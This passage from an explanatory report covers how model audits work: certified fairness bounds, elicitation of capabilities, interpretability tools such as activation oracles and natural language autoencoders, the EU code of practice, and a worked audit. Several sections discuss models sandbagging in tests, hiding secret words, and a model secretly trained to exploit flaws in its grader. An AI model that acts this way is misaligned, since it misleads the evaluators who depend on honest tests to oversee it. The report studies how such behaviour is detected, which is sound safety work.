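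Certification reduces accuracy somewhat, because classifiers can't distinguish between people in the same cell. The most accurate classifiers using FARE were up to 1.5 points less accurate than those using the original data. The certified limits can also be loose. In one example with health records, a classifier was 79.3 percent accurate and had a measured gap of 26.2 points between age groups, but the certificate guaranteed only that the gap was at most 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the certified limit.

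For privacy, a limit of 39.1 points guarantees that no adversary can identify a person's age group with an average accuracy above about 70 percent, but few people would call the attribute hidden. On five new prediction tasks, the certificates were even weaker, at 48 to 73 points for representations with measured gaps of at most 20.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the developer choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. The method trains an encoder, trains an adversary against it, and measures the gap on people it has set aside. If the upper confidence limit on the gap is too high, the method returns no encoder. On three datasets, it kept the gap within the chosen maximum in at least 90 percent of runs, as intended. Several methods without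 such guarantees met the maximum on validation data but often exceeded it on new data.

Luo and colleagues also found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap they were aiming for. However, their proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice they train an ordinary network to approximate it, so a stronger adversary could break their guarantee but not FARE's.

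### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Nobody has a comparable certificate for abilities that take many steps, such as writing software. Evaluators instead try to elicit the model's best performance and treat it as an upper limit on what the model will do after release. Whether that limit holds depends on which risk they are worried about.

If the concern is misuse, testers need at least as much skill, time, money and data as the people who might adapt the model. A well-funded team may easily outdo a lone criminal, but it cannot match everyone who might download a popular open-weight model over several years. A company that keeps the weights private can repeat its tests when better methods appear and withdraw the model if necessary, but a developer who publishes the weights would need a test that covers methods nobody has invented yet.

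A model may also perform worse in tests than it could. Researchers call this "sandbagging" when it is strategic. Fine-tuning can correct it only if the training tasks include the kind on which the model holds back. Suppose an evaluator has ten kinds of dangerous task, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on just one kind, and that kind is among the five used for testing, nothing in training directly corrects the underperformance.

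The training must also reward better performance. Human demonstrations may teach a model to work like a person even when its own best strategy is quite different, and graders cannot reward an excellent answer over a good one if they cannot tell the two apart.

Evaluators can partly check how much a failed search proves by planting an ability in a copy of the model, as in the experiments with password-locked models, and searching for it. If their method misses the planted ability, its failure to find one in the real model proves little. Even a method that finds it could miss a natural ability, because planted abilities may be easier to find.

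### Searching for properties that nobody listed

All these tests start from a named property or task. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, search a model's activations without a label chosen in advance. But someone has to interpret the features a sparse autoencoder finds, and it may have no feature for the concept that matters.

*Activation oracles*, a newer tool, are language models trained to take another model's representations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) tested these oracles on models with secrets, including some fine-tuned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. An oracle does not need a new set of labels for each property, but someone still has to ask it the right question.

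*Natural language autoencoders* do not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a representation h in words z and another to rebuild the representation from those words. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt representation. A description scores well if it contains what the second model needs to rebuild h. The descriptions often mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the context only implies.

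Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to audit a model that its trainers had secretly taught to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents using the tool could identify this training as the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual symptoms, such as a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

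Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the most direct evidence on inferences a model makes without being asked. They tested the language model Qwen3-8B on three attributes: a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period when a book was written. After removing texts that gave the answer away, they asked Qwen for each attribute in 32 different wordings, showing it either the text or descriptions of its own representations of that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. An auditor who only questioned the model would therefore have underestimated what its representations reveal. However, some of the inference may come from the model that wrote the descriptions, since it had extra training.

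The tool can also compare two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted an original model's representations from those of a fine-tuned copy with a secret word and had the tool describe the difference. The table gives these studies' measured hit rates and false alarms.

| Study | What the tool had to find | Hit rate | Comparison or false alarms |
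|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues, standard tool | Secret word | 9.2% | not given here |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues, after extra training | Secret word | 35.8% | Other models' secret words mostly below 2% |
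| Bazzani and Mossing | Signs that a model knows it invented a fact | Varied widely between training runs | About 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Signs that a model suspects a test | True rate unknown | 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts |

Both of the coding transcripts in the last row were conversations about designing tests, so they may not be real errors.

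At these rates, a hit is much more informative than a miss. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model conceals a particular word or doesn't. The tool reports the word 35.8 percent of the time when the model conceals it and 2 percent of the time when it doesn't. A hit raises the probability that the model conceals the word from 50 percent to 95 percent, while a miss lowers it only to 0.642/(0.642 + 0.98), or about 40 percent.

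Repeating the search may not help much, because some misses are systematic. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the tool for another model, Gemma-3-12B, the same kind of extra training, it still could not find the words it had almost never found before. The result can also depend on the layer searched. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not. More training does not necessarily help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about a book's period late in training, even as they became better for rebuilding the representation.

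The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes, especially ones that recur across several words of the text, and confirming them with other methods. Denamganaï used the rebuilding model as a judge in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It ranked the correct description of a representation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the correct description in just one false claim, it ranked the correct one higher in only 60.2 percent of 35 cases (95 percent interval about 47 to 73 percent), so the judge may have done no better than chance.

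A tool that rebuilds representations accurately doesn't necessarily make true statements about them. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that one tool, whose training began with implausible statements, rebuilt representations nearly as well as usual even though 99.3 percent of its own statements were implausible.

Such tools may also merely rephrase the text near the representation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to reading representations in natural language. Secret-word models are a good test because the word never appears in the text. An auditor who finds an unexpected trait should check whether the text states it, then collect labels and train an ordinary probe.

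### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns some of these conditions into commitments. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

Companies that sign this chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods such as fine-tuning, prompting, tools and extra computing time. They must try to minimise the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could do and reflect how people will use the model, including the tools available to it. The chapter also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which is the closest it comes to covering properties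 that nobody listed.

These commitments cover effort and deployment well. But "state of the art" changes over time and doesn't specify a number of examples or an amount of computing power, so a company still has to justify its own budget. The developer of a small, narrow-purpose classifier has no obligations under this chapter, no matter how much the classifier leaks.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a language model reads complaints to a bank, summarises each in one sentence and chooses a department to handle it. The developer plans to send the model's representations to a contractor and later publish its weights. She claims that the representations do not reveal whether a customer is a native English speaker, and that the model cannot write working programs, because she kept code out of its training data.

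For the language claim, the auditor collects one complaint from each of 60,000 customers, half of them native speakers. He trains probes on 40,000 of the complaints, uses 10,000 to choose layers and settings, and tests on the last 10,000. He also gets labelled complaints to a telephone company to see whether the results hold in a new setting.

He chooses eight kinds of probe, including linear ones, networks of several sizes and sets of decision trees. Since he will report the best of the eight, he widens the margin of error on the final test from 1.0 to 1.4 points. His controls are random labels, a copy of the model with random weights, the general model the developer started from, and a classifier trained on the raw text. He also plants a faint artificial signal in half of the representations and checks that the probes find it. He tests age and gender in the same way, although they were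 not part of the developer's claim.

For the programming claim, he fine-tunes the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 worked solutions, using several methods, and tests it on 300 new problems each time. He also gives it a programming manual in the prompt. For comparison, he fine-tunes a copy with random weights and an unfiltered twin that he has trained to hide its programming ability behind a password. The twin shows whether his methods can find an ability that is there. If he also measures excess description length, he can see how much information the training adds. He also reads natural language descriptions of representations sampled from several layers, looking for traits that nobody listed.

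The table shows what he could claim after different results. The programming claims cover only the methods he tried, so once the developer publishes the weights, a better method could overturn them.

| Result | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|
| The best probe for native language scores 50.5%, and the probes find the planted signal | None of these trained probes is likely to exceed 52% on complaints from this bank's customers |
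| Linear probes score 50.5%, but a larger network scores 58% | The contractor could extract some information about native language, though not with these linear probes |
| The larger network scores 58% at the bank and 51% at the telephone company, but 57% there after retraining | Native language leaks in both settings, but an attacker needs labelled examples from each |
| A probe on the copy with random weights also scores 58% | Native language leaks, but there is no sign that training caused it |
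| The model solves none of the 300 problems after any training, while the locked twin recovers after 100 solutions | With these methods and at most 10,000 solutions, its success rate on similar problems is probably below 1% |
| Neither the model nor the locked twin solves any problems | Nothing about the model's programming ability, because the methods missed an ability that was there |
| The model solves 60% after 100 solutions, while the copy with random weights solves none after 10,000 | Programming is a latent capability, so the developer's claim is false |
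| The model reaches 60% only after 10,000 solutions, while the locked twin needs 100 | The filter made programming much harder to bring out, but someone with 10,000 solutions can still get the model to do it |
| Descriptions repeatedly mention that customers are in debt, although their complaints do not say so | Debt may be readable from the representations, and the auditor should collect labels and test it |
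| Descriptions mention no unexpected traits | The search found nothing in the sampled layers and complaints, and other traits may still be readable |
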